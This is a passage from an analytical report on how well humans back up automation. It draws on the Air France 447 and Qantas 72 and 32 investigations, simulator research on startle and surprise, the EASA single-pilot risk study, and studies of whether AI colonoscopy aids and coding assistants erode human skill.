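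Their success also made the weakness harder to see. Air France pilots had reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its flight data after the crash. Airbus, Air France and the regulators all knew that the probes could ice up. They concentrated on improving the probes and considered the remaining risk covered because there was a procedure and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Air France began fitting new probes to its aircraft two days before the accident.

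Thirteen successes in a row are limited evidence that crews can reliably handle this situation. Even if one crew in five lost control, 13 crews in a row would all keep it about once in 18 times. The safety classification, as with MCAS, was "major" and rested on the assumption that the crew would fly the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that this assumption did not hold in this accident.

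The most useful comparison is another flight, which BEA left out of the 13 because it had no crew report. In 2003 both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. So Air France 447 was not the only flight whose pilots pulled up after the autopilot disconnected, and a crew could recover if they believed the stall warning.

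### Startle and surprise

The BEA uses "startle effect" loosely to cover two different reactions, startle and surprise. Startle is a brief, involuntary reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. The muscles tense and the heart speeds up, and the reflex is over in a second or two, though the stress can last longer. Surprise is a reaction to something that doesn't match expectations, which need not be sudden or intense. A pilot who notices that the fuel gauge is lower than it should be is surprised but probably not startled.

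In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) proposed a model of how startle and surprise affect pilots. A pilot's understanding of the situation determines where he looks and how he interprets the instruments. When something doesn't fit, he has to adjust or replace that understanding, which takes mental effort. Stress makes this harder by narrowing his attention to whatever seems most threatening, so he may miss the sign that would explain the rest. Until he has a new understanding, he can only act on the old one or react to one signal at a time.

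Startle may account for the copilot's first pull on the stick. BEA found this fairly easy to understand, given the shock of the alarm, the turbulence and a small drop in the displayed altitude. It is much harder to explain why he kept pulling. BEA offers several possibilities, including that he was absorbed in levelling the wings, and that he was carrying out a climb he had wanted to make before anything went wrong.

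He may also have formed a new but mistaken belief that the aircraft was flying too fast. A minute and a half after the disconnection he said he had the impression that they "have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which are reasonable responses to overspeed. Loud airflow, a shaking airframe, and a screen message that gave a maximum speed but no minimum were all compatible with that belief. Pilots' training materials at the time associated the shaking with overspeed as well as stalling, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall. If this is right, he was no longer surprised and was responding fairly sensibly to the situation he thought he was in.

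*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) measured part of this process in a simulator, where pilots had to respond to sounds while they dealt with in-flight events. The more severe a pilot's startle, the longer the pilot took to respond to the sounds. This relationship did not appear when whole scenarios were compared, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload and in how much hand-flying they required. So startle slows thinking somewhat, but how much else the pilot has to do may matter more.

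### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

All three pilots of Air France 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the copilots within the previous six months. In the exercise, they knew the fault was coming, and it occurred just after take-off, with no alarms and with the stall protection still working. Over the Atlantic, the same fault occurred in cruise with a string of alarms and messages, and none of the pilots recognised it.

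Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether this is a general problem in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013; described in a 2015 news release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots must practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both as it is presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a great deal. The researchers' explanation was that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when they need it.

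*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested only stalls. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls in predictable scenarios, then recovered from two more in a moving simulator that could reproduce the behaviour of a stalled aircraft. They expected one of these stalls and were surprised by the other. A conference paper on the experiment, *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (2017), reports that the pilots had significantly more difficulty following parts of the standard recovery procedure when surprised, although they had just practised it. Differences in ability between pilots cannot explain this result, because each pilot flew both versions.

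Both experiments had small samples, but their results agree, and they isolate the effect of surprise, which an accident investigation cannot do. BEA could only speculate about what Air France 447's crew would have done with a moment's warning. In the experiments, the same people performed worse when the only intended difference was that they did not expect the emergency.

### From the simulator to the air

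Real flights provide too few cases for a comparison like this. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a 2025 paper on pilot trainees, gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. So researchers have to rely on simulators, whose results can err in either direction.

Pilots in a simulator know that nobody will die and that something will probably go wrong. Surprise is likely to be stronger in flight, so the experiments may understate its effect. But the experiments mostly measure whether pilots follow a procedure, and pilots can depart from a procedure and still land safely, as the 13 crews in BEA's study did. A drop in procedural accuracy in the simulator therefore doesn't imply an equal rise in the chance of a crash.

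Real flights have shown a similar kind of effect to the simulator studies. Crews who had heard the stall warning during earlier airspeed failures told investigators that it surprised them, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation. Colgan Air 3407 also crashed in 2009, in New York State, after its crew pulled back during a stall and overrode the automatic system designed to lower the nose. Pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours of training, so ignorance of the procedure does not plausibly explain either accident. Surprise therefore seems to impair pilots' performance in real emergencies too, although the simulator studies do not show how often this is fatal.

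### Training for events that nobody can list

The BEA recommended that the European regulator bring surprise into training scenarios. By 2015, both European and American regulators had included startle and surprise in their rules on training pilots to prevent and recover from upsets. Bainbridge noted that instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so the hope is that pilots can learn to work out what is happening when it isn't what they expected.

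Annemarie Landman, who led the 2017 studies, described a test of this to PsyPost (2018). One group of pilots trained on one-sided, predictable scenarios and another on varied, unpredictable ones. The unpredictable training was meant to give pilots a better mental model of the aircraft by forcing them to make sense of each situation. According to the study, published later that year, this training helped pilots more in unexpected situations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests. These results are encouraging because they suggest that the training improved pilots' handling of the unexpected rather than their flying in general.

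Later results are more mixed. In Landman's (2023) study of stall training, one group of pilots brought about the stall themselves and felt it develop, while another started from a paused situation and had to recover immediately. In a surprise test afterwards, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt significantly more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concludes that pilots benefit from experiencing how a stall develops, even though this breaks the procedure of recovering at the first sign. Air France 447's copilots had practised only the approach to a stall, at low altitude and in exercises where they expected the warning.

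Airlines have also taught pilots short routines for steadying themselves before they act. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one such routine in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, and later surveyed pilots who had used one on real flights in *Recovery from startle and surprise* (2025). Interviews and surveys can show whether pilots remember a routine under pressure and find it helpful, but not whether they flew better for it, because nobody knows how the same flights would have gone without it.

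The basic science is also unsettled. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects* recommends training with varied, unexpected scenarios, but lists as open questions how intense an event must be to startle a pilot, which events cause startle and which cause surprise, and how much a pilot's experience matters.

In experiments of this kind, the researchers always know what the emergency is, and they choose one with a correct response so that they can score the pilots. Better experiments will not remove this limit. The pilots had trouble finding the correct response even though they had already learned it. A failure that nobody foresaw may have no established response, so pilots probably perform better in these studies than they would in such a failure.

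This makes responses that work without a diagnosis especially valuable. BEA argues that the immediate actions when airspeed readings fail should be automatic reflexes that require no deeper understanding of the problem. If the copilot had held a normal cruise attitude, corrected the roll gently and set a known thrust, it would not have mattered whether he thought he was flying too fast, too slowly or through a storm that had disrupted the instruments. Instructors can teach this response without listing every fault that might call for it. But crews need to practise it at the altitude where they will use it, and the aircraft must stay controllable while they think. The MAX crews' aircraft did not, because MCAS kept moving the stabiliser.

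BEA also asked regulators to consider changes that would leave the crew with less to work out: a message that identifies the failure directly, an angle-of-attack display that pilots can read, and a stall warning that keeps working at very low speeds.

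## Qantas 72 and Qantas 32: unforeseen failures that crews contained

Two Qantas flights are among the best evidence that human backup can work. In October 2008, false data made the flight computers of an Airbus A330 push its nose down twice. In November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst, and its fragments cut hundreds of wires. The designers had not prepared for either failure in the form it took, but both crews landed and nobody died. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated both flights in enough detail to roughly separate what the pilots added from what would have gone well without them.

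### Qantas 72: false data from one unit

On an A330, computers read the pilot's stick and move the control surfaces. They also act on their own to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so they need accurate readings of the angle of attack. Three independent units supply these, each from its own sensor.

According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers compared the three readings. If the first or second differed sharply from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false spike well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. In over 28 million flight hours, Qantas 72 is the only known flight on which the flaw moved an aircraft.

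The flaw mattered that day because one unit started sending spikes in its air data, probably by labeling the value of one quantity as another. Its self-tests were not designed to detect this, so it passed on the false data as valid. The investigators never established what triggered the fault.

The aircraft was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the data went bad, and the captain took the controls. He soon got brief warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast. The speed and altitude on his display were jumping around, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. Nothing else suggested a stall or overspeed, so he flew by the steady instruments.

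Two minutes into the problem, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up, and less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

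By then fault messages were scrolling too fast for the crew to work through, and they concluded that the display was no longer helping. They phoned the airline's engineers in Sydney. The engineers noticed that one data unit was common to the messages, but suggested switching off a flight control computer. The crew did so, and the false warnings continued. The crew were also wrong about which backup mode the flight controls had entered. Shutting down the faulty data unit would have stopped the spikes, but its fault messages concerned its motion sensors rather than its air data.

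The crew contained the failure without solving it. They expected the nose to drop again and knew people were hurt, so they diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. The captain disconnected the automatic throttle, trimmed by hand and flew manually for the rest of the flight. He descended in wide circles, and the crew tested the controls while still above 10,000 feet. AINonline's *When Automation Fails, Qantas Pilot Employs Military Training* (2017) describes him as constantly worried during the approach that the aircraft would pitch down again. He landed 50 minutes after the first drop.

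The evidence that he saved the aircraft from its own computers is weak. Each nose-down command was brief, and the ATSB thinks it very unlikely that the design flaw could have led to anything worse. The pilots couldn't prevent the injuries either, because the aircraft did not respond to their controls during the critical two seconds. A second autopilot worked for 15 seconds before the crew disconnected it, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, so automation might have kept the aircraft in cruise for a while longer.

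The automation could not detect that its information about the flight was wrong and change the plan. The captain worked out which instruments to trust, and the crew decided not to continue to Perth because the aircraft had twice done something they could not explain. When smaller failures followed, the second officer controlled the cabin pressure by hand, and the crew planned a visual approach and manual braking because the automatic systems for these tasks had faults.

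### Qantas 32: an engine burst and 650 cut wires

Qantas 32 had left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard and was climbing through 7,000 feet when the crew heard two bangs. According to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), an oil fire had separated a turbine disc from its shaft in the inner left engine. The disc sped up until it burst, and fragments went through the wing and the belly.

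Engineers had anticipated that an engine could burst. Certification rules required them to show that they had minimised the danger, and the accepted method was to trace the paths of fragments of set sizes, such as one third of a disc, and analyse each scenario separately. The damage on Qantas 32 exceeded what they had modelled. One fragment cut wiring in the wing, and another cut wiring in the belly that served as a backup for some of the same systems. The aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, the lift devices on the front of the wings, much of its braking and the ability to dump fuel.

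The captain first selected the autopilot modes that hold altitude and heading. He expected the automatic throttle to reduce thrust as the aircraft levelled off, but noticed that it had stopped working and reduced thrust himself. The first officer began working through the fault messages, which the A380 displays in order of priority with a procedure for each. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they worked. The first round of procedures took about 50 minutes, partly because some reappeared after the crew had completed them.

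At one point the crew doubted the display because it showed faults in the hydraulic system driven by the right-wing engines, although the damage was on the left. They called up the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over, and decided that the display was probably working and that they should follow it. Airbus later confirmed that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft.

Both crews looked for something to check the suspect information against before they decided whether to rely on it. The Qantas 72 crew stopped relying on the fault display, the Qantas 32 crew kept using theirs, and both decisions were right. A general habit of trusting or distrusting automation would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

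The Qantas 32 crew mostly did what the procedures told them, which is less heroic than the idea of pilots improvising their way home, but they also made several decisions that no procedure could make for them:

- They declined to transfer more fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. The investigators did not establish that a transfer would have been dangerous. Simulator tests later showed that the aircraft was controllable with every fuel imbalance tried, so the cautious choice at least cost little.
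- They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern and again each time they changed its configuration for landing.
- When the landing software gave no result, they worked out why they might be asking it the wrong question. They had entered the maximum permitted landing weight and nine failed systems, and the software had added a safety margin for each failure. With the real weight, 41 tonnes higher, it added the margin only once and showed that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare.

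The crew did not need to brake as hard as possible, and the aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. Airbus calculated that maximum braking would have stopped it in 2,300 metres.

On the ground, the crew could not shut down one engine, fuel was leaking from the wing, and the brakes had reached 900 °C. They had to choose between using the escape slides, which was faster, and waiting for stairs. The ATSB cites an American study in which 8 per cent of people involved in emergency evacuations were injured, 2 per cent seriously. At those rates, evacuating 469 people would have injured about 37 of them, nine seriously, although some injuries in the study were caused by the emergency and not the evacuation. Firefighters were already covering the fuel with foam, so the crew waited for stairs and kept the slides ready in case the situation got worse, and nobody aboard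 was hurt.

The pilots also missed a call from cabin staff who had seen the damage. They mistook the emergency line's horn for another system warning and silenced it. The second officer later went to look for himself. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed him to the seat-back screen, where the tail camera showed the fuel leak.

### What the crews had in their favour

Most of the five conditions for a rescue held on both flights, and mostly for reasons unconnected with the pilots' talent.

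| | Qantas 72 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the failure began | 37,000 feet | about 7,000 feet |
| Time from failure to landing | 52 minutes | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Pilots aboard | 3 | 5 |
| Captain's flying experience | 13,592 hours | 15,140 hours |
| Flight controls | normal response, except for about 2 seconds in each drop | reduced, but enough to fly and land |
| Usable information | two steady sets of instruments | accurate fault messages |
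| Weather | clear | clear |

The state of the controls probably mattered most. Both aircraft stayed flyable while the crews worked out what had failed, so a slow or partly wrong diagnosis was survivable. On the 737 MAX, each minute of confusion made the aircraft harder to hold. The crews' own decisions also partly explain the time in the table. It was not obvious that an A380 with a burst engine and a leaking tank should circle for about 70 minutes, and a more frightened crew might have rushed back to the runway before they knew what still worked.

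The Qantas 72 captain also had independent information, because the false data reached only one of the displays. If all three units had failed in the same way, he would have had nothing steady to fly by. He was also right to disbelieve a stall warning, though the same decision helped cause the crash of Air France 447. Unlike that crew, he could check the warning in daylight against instruments that the fault had not affected.

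The extra pilots on Qantas 32 may not have been essential to its safe outcome. The flight had five pilots aboard, with over 72,000 flying hours between them, because a check captain was in training and a supervisor had come to watch. The extra pilots talked to the passengers, looked at the damage and calculated the landing distance. But the ATSB judged that the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way alone. They might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks, but the ATSB thought this unlikely to have affected safety.

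### Rescues that nobody counts

The ATSB had to make that judgement without hearing how the crew handled the first hour. The A380's cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it continued recording after landing while people tried to stop the engine, overwriting everything before the approach. A crash normally ends the recording and preserves the crew's last minutes, but after a safe landing the recorder can keep running and record over the emergency. The ATSB used this case to argue for longer recordings, and in January 2013 an expert panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, recommended 15 hours.

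Most rescues are never investigated, so the problem of a missing recording doesn't even arise. Agencies investigate crashes, injuries and serious damage. If a crew notices a fault, deals with it and arrives on time, there may be a line in a maintenance log or nothing at all. The record therefore overrepresents the failures of human backup.

The distortion can be very large. Suppose crews contain a share $r$ of dangerous failures, that every failure they don't contain enters the record, and that a share $q$ of the contained ones does too. The record will then show a success rate of

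$$\frac{rq}{rq + (1-r)}.$$

If crews contain 99 failures in 100 but only one success in 100 is recorded, they appear to succeed about half the time. If 60 per cent of successes are recorded, they appear to succeed 98 per cent of the time. Estimating the value of human backup from accident reports therefore requires knowing $q$, the share of successes that are recorded, which is usually unknown.

Investigators can recover some of the missing cases by searching data that aircraft record on every flight. Air France found unreported airspeed failures this way after the crash of flight 447. The ATSB's investigation of Qantas 72 also found two other flights with the same kind of data spikes. One, in September 2006, involved the same aircraft and unit. Neither flight involved a pitch-down. Without the Qantas 72 accident, the 2006 case would probably have remained an odd fault on an uneventful flight.

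That case also shows why counting flights on which a malfunction did no harm can overstate how well pilots handle failures. The nose did not drop in 2006, so the crew had no pitch-down to recover from. If 90 out of 100 malfunctions would have been harmless whatever anyone did, and crews saved the aircraft in nine of the other ten, 99 flights would land safely, but the pilots' success rate when they were needed would be 90 per cent. The same caution applies to some extent to the 13 A330 and A340 crews who kept control after losing their airspeed readings, since small control inputs and a short wait were nearly enough.

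A fair count would therefore include only failures that would have ended badly if the person had done nothing, and investigators can seldom be sure of that. It should also exclude faults with a ready-made procedure, because this report is about unforeseen situations. A pilot who shuts down an overheating engine from a checklist has done something useful, but the designers foresaw that fault. By this standard, Qantas 32 counts because no automatic system could have landed that aircraft. Qantas 72 probably counts too, though more for the diversion and landing than for the recovery from the two drops.

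### What removing one pilot would cost

Another way to judge the value of human backup is to study what would happen with less of it, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done for airliners. EASA cites advances in technology and the needs of industry as the reasons for considering smaller crews. The study covered two proposals. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would fly the take-off and landing, but one would be alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rested. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

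Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), a study for EASA, assessed the risks of extended minimum-crew operations and single-pilot operations. According to AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the study concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. EASA wants more research and new technology before it takes the idea further.

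AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits could not adequately reduce: a lone pilot might fall ill, get tired or doze off, and would have nobody to cross-check their actions. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, adds workload, security, and small threats that become errors because nobody deals with them. IFALPA has an interest in keeping two pilots employed, but its list mostly repeats the regulator's.

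The study found a lack of proof that one pilot is enough. It did not show that flights with one pilot would crash more often, or measure how much the second pilot adds to safety. The regulator has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, whereas Boeing assumed in its assessment of the 737 MAX that the pilots would cope.

Qantas 72 gives a rough idea of what the cruise proposal would mean in an emergency. The first officer had left for a rest break about a minute and a half before the data went bad, and a second officer had taken his seat. The captain wanted him back within two minutes, but he returned only after seven, when both drops were over. He had to come through a cabin where people had just been thrown around. A lone captain would have spent those seven minutes flying by hand, working out which instruments were right, reading fault messages and making the announcements.

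The captain of Qantas 72 might have managed alone. His first reactions, to fly by the steady instruments and to pull back when the nose dropped, did not depend on anyone else. But the rest of the work would have piled up, and nobody would have been there to notice if he misread the situation. On the Lion Air flight that survived, the spare pilot saw that the aircraft was diving. By the ATSB's account, the fifth pilot on Qantas 32 was a convenience, but it doesn't follow that a second pilot is.

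According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, before EASA reconsiders single-pilot operations, it wants cockpits to have systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, along with various autonomous backups. Most of these would add automation with its own unforeseen failures, and the remaining pilot would be the backup for those too.

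## Endoscopists in Poland: skill after months of AI help

At four clinics in Poland, doctors worked with an AI on some days and without it on others. Their unaided results were about a fifth worse after the AI arrived than before. This comparison comes closer to measuring how automation affects skill than an accident report can, since a report describes what a crew did in an emergency but can rarely show how years of automation had already changed their abilities.

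The doctors were endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube. In a colonoscopy they look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and remove them. The AI analyses the camera image and marks anything that looks like a growth. If it is switched off or breaks down, the doctor has to find the growths alone. (Whether doctors notice the mistakes of an AI that is still running is a separate question.)

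### What the clinics recorded

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, but the measure doesn't count adenomas after the first. A doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as one who finds all four. The rate also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas or cancer.

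The clinics installed the AI in November and December 2021 for a trial in which it was turned on or off depending on the date. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation, while the doctors got used to the system, and compared roughly three months before with three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

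| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but its true size is quite uncertain. The rate fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

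The five women among the endoscopists accounted for roughly two-thirds of the drop, though. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's went from 25.2 to 22.4, a fall that could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26.4 per cent.

Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies, and they found eight cancers, compared with six before. If they were missing more growths, they were mostly missing the less dangerous ones.

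### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of other changes at about the same time. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could have lowered detection by tiring or rushing the doctors. The waiting-list patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Statistical adjustment can't exclude this possibility, partly because the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37 per cent of cases.

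The study had no control group of clinics that went through the same winter without AI, and one would have helped a great deal. Switching the AI on and off by date doesn't replace a control group, because it only compares aided and unaided work by doctors who had all been exposed to AI.

The 25.3 per cent is ambiguous for the same reason. It is lower than the doctors' rate without AI in the autumn, although not significantly. All three rates could have arisen either because the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up about half of the loss, or because that winter's patients had fewer adenomas and the AI gave its usual modest boost.

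Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, took this to mean that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues concede that the pattern could be regression to the mean, since a clinic whose rate was high by luck in autumn will probably have a lower one in winter. That might explain why those two clinics had the largest drops, but it doesn't explain why rates fell at all four.

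Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The endoscopists did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. They were still getting plenty of practice, so ordinary skill decay is a poor explanation.

If the AI did cause the drop, it more likely changed how the doctors searched. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when it is off.

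In a letter of the same title to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

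The Polish team became more cautious over time. Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters, printed alongside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026) similarly classed the finding as a "signal" in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis published in October that uses this grade for single studies and for designs open to other explanations.

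### Studies that found no loss

A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one centre for three years. Half of its endoscopy rooms had AI, and the researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies from those rooms with as many from the others. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent kept improving in the rooms without AI. Those who started lower showed no significant change.

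Over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the study reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI. Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors had found far more invasive cancers without the AI than with it, and suggested that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, too large for an AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. That is plausible, but the same difference could have inflated the unaided detection rate, which weakens the study's evidence against skill loss.

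The closest thing to a direct test comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in all. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. (Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.)

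| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced group improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

This contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the loss of skill may be real but temporary. The studies also used different measures. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall in the Polish data, and a loss confined to small growths might not show up in a count that starts at five millimetres. The Norwegian veterans also gained nothing from the AI, which suggests that they never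 relied on it much. The uncertainty is large enough that their detection rate could have fallen from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as big a fall as the Polish one.

### Which skills pilots keep

Pilots have worked with automation for far longer than endoscopists. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

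The pilots had lost surprisingly little of their manual flying skill. Flying the arrival with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, they went off course once in 48 attempts. They strayed from assigned speeds and altitudes more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks than with hand-flying. None had kept up the older method of navigation, in which the pilot tunes radio beacons and tracks the aircraft's position without a computer's map. When they had to use it, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings and introduced three failures, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong.

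Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that showed the same division. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Bainbridge expected operators to lose both their touch on the controls and their knowledge of the process without practice, and these results suggest that mental skills fade first.

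One likely reason is that instruments prompt pilots as they fly by hand. If the nose drifts up, the pilot sees it on an instrument, pushes the nose down, and sees whether the correction was enough. Nothing in the cockpit prompts a pilot to remember the fourth step of a procedure or to notice that two readings cannot both be true. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

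Pilots who fly with automation also practise some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to practise flying by hand, but none practised the old navigation methods. Supervising the computer could in principle maintain pilots' mental skills if they follow what it is doing. But pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the automation was flying, compared with 7 per cent when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

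The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how good they used to be, but its results fit the Polish figures quite well. Endoscopists steer the tube by hand whether or not the AI is on, and they reached the end of the large bowel in about 99 per cent of examinations both before and after the AI was introduced. Any decline in their skill was in searching, the part the AI had started to do for them.

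Human backup depends mostly on the skills that fade faster. Someone who takes over in an unforeseen failure first has to work out what is happening. This requires monitoring, diagnosis and recall, which people don't practise when the work is automated.

### Skills that people never acquire

Experienced endoscopists and pilots learned their work before automation was introduced, but newcomers may not learn to do it unaided. Air France 447's copilots, for example, had never learned to fly by hand at high altitude.

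Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised trial. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. About half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The AI group did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

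The trial assigned access to the AI at random, so its result is much better evidence of cause than the Polish study provides. However, it covered only one session with one library, so it cannot show the effects of working this way for years. How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But the developers chose their own approach, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

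Other trials point both ways. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them:

- About 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam they sat without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable harm in the exam.
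- In trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results and harmed later unaided ones, mostly among people who had asked for solutions.
- In a trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain was still there a week later.

Trainee endoscopists may even benefit from AI help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The evidence is weaker than the total of 6,000 patients suggests, because there were only three doctors in each group and one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the gap.

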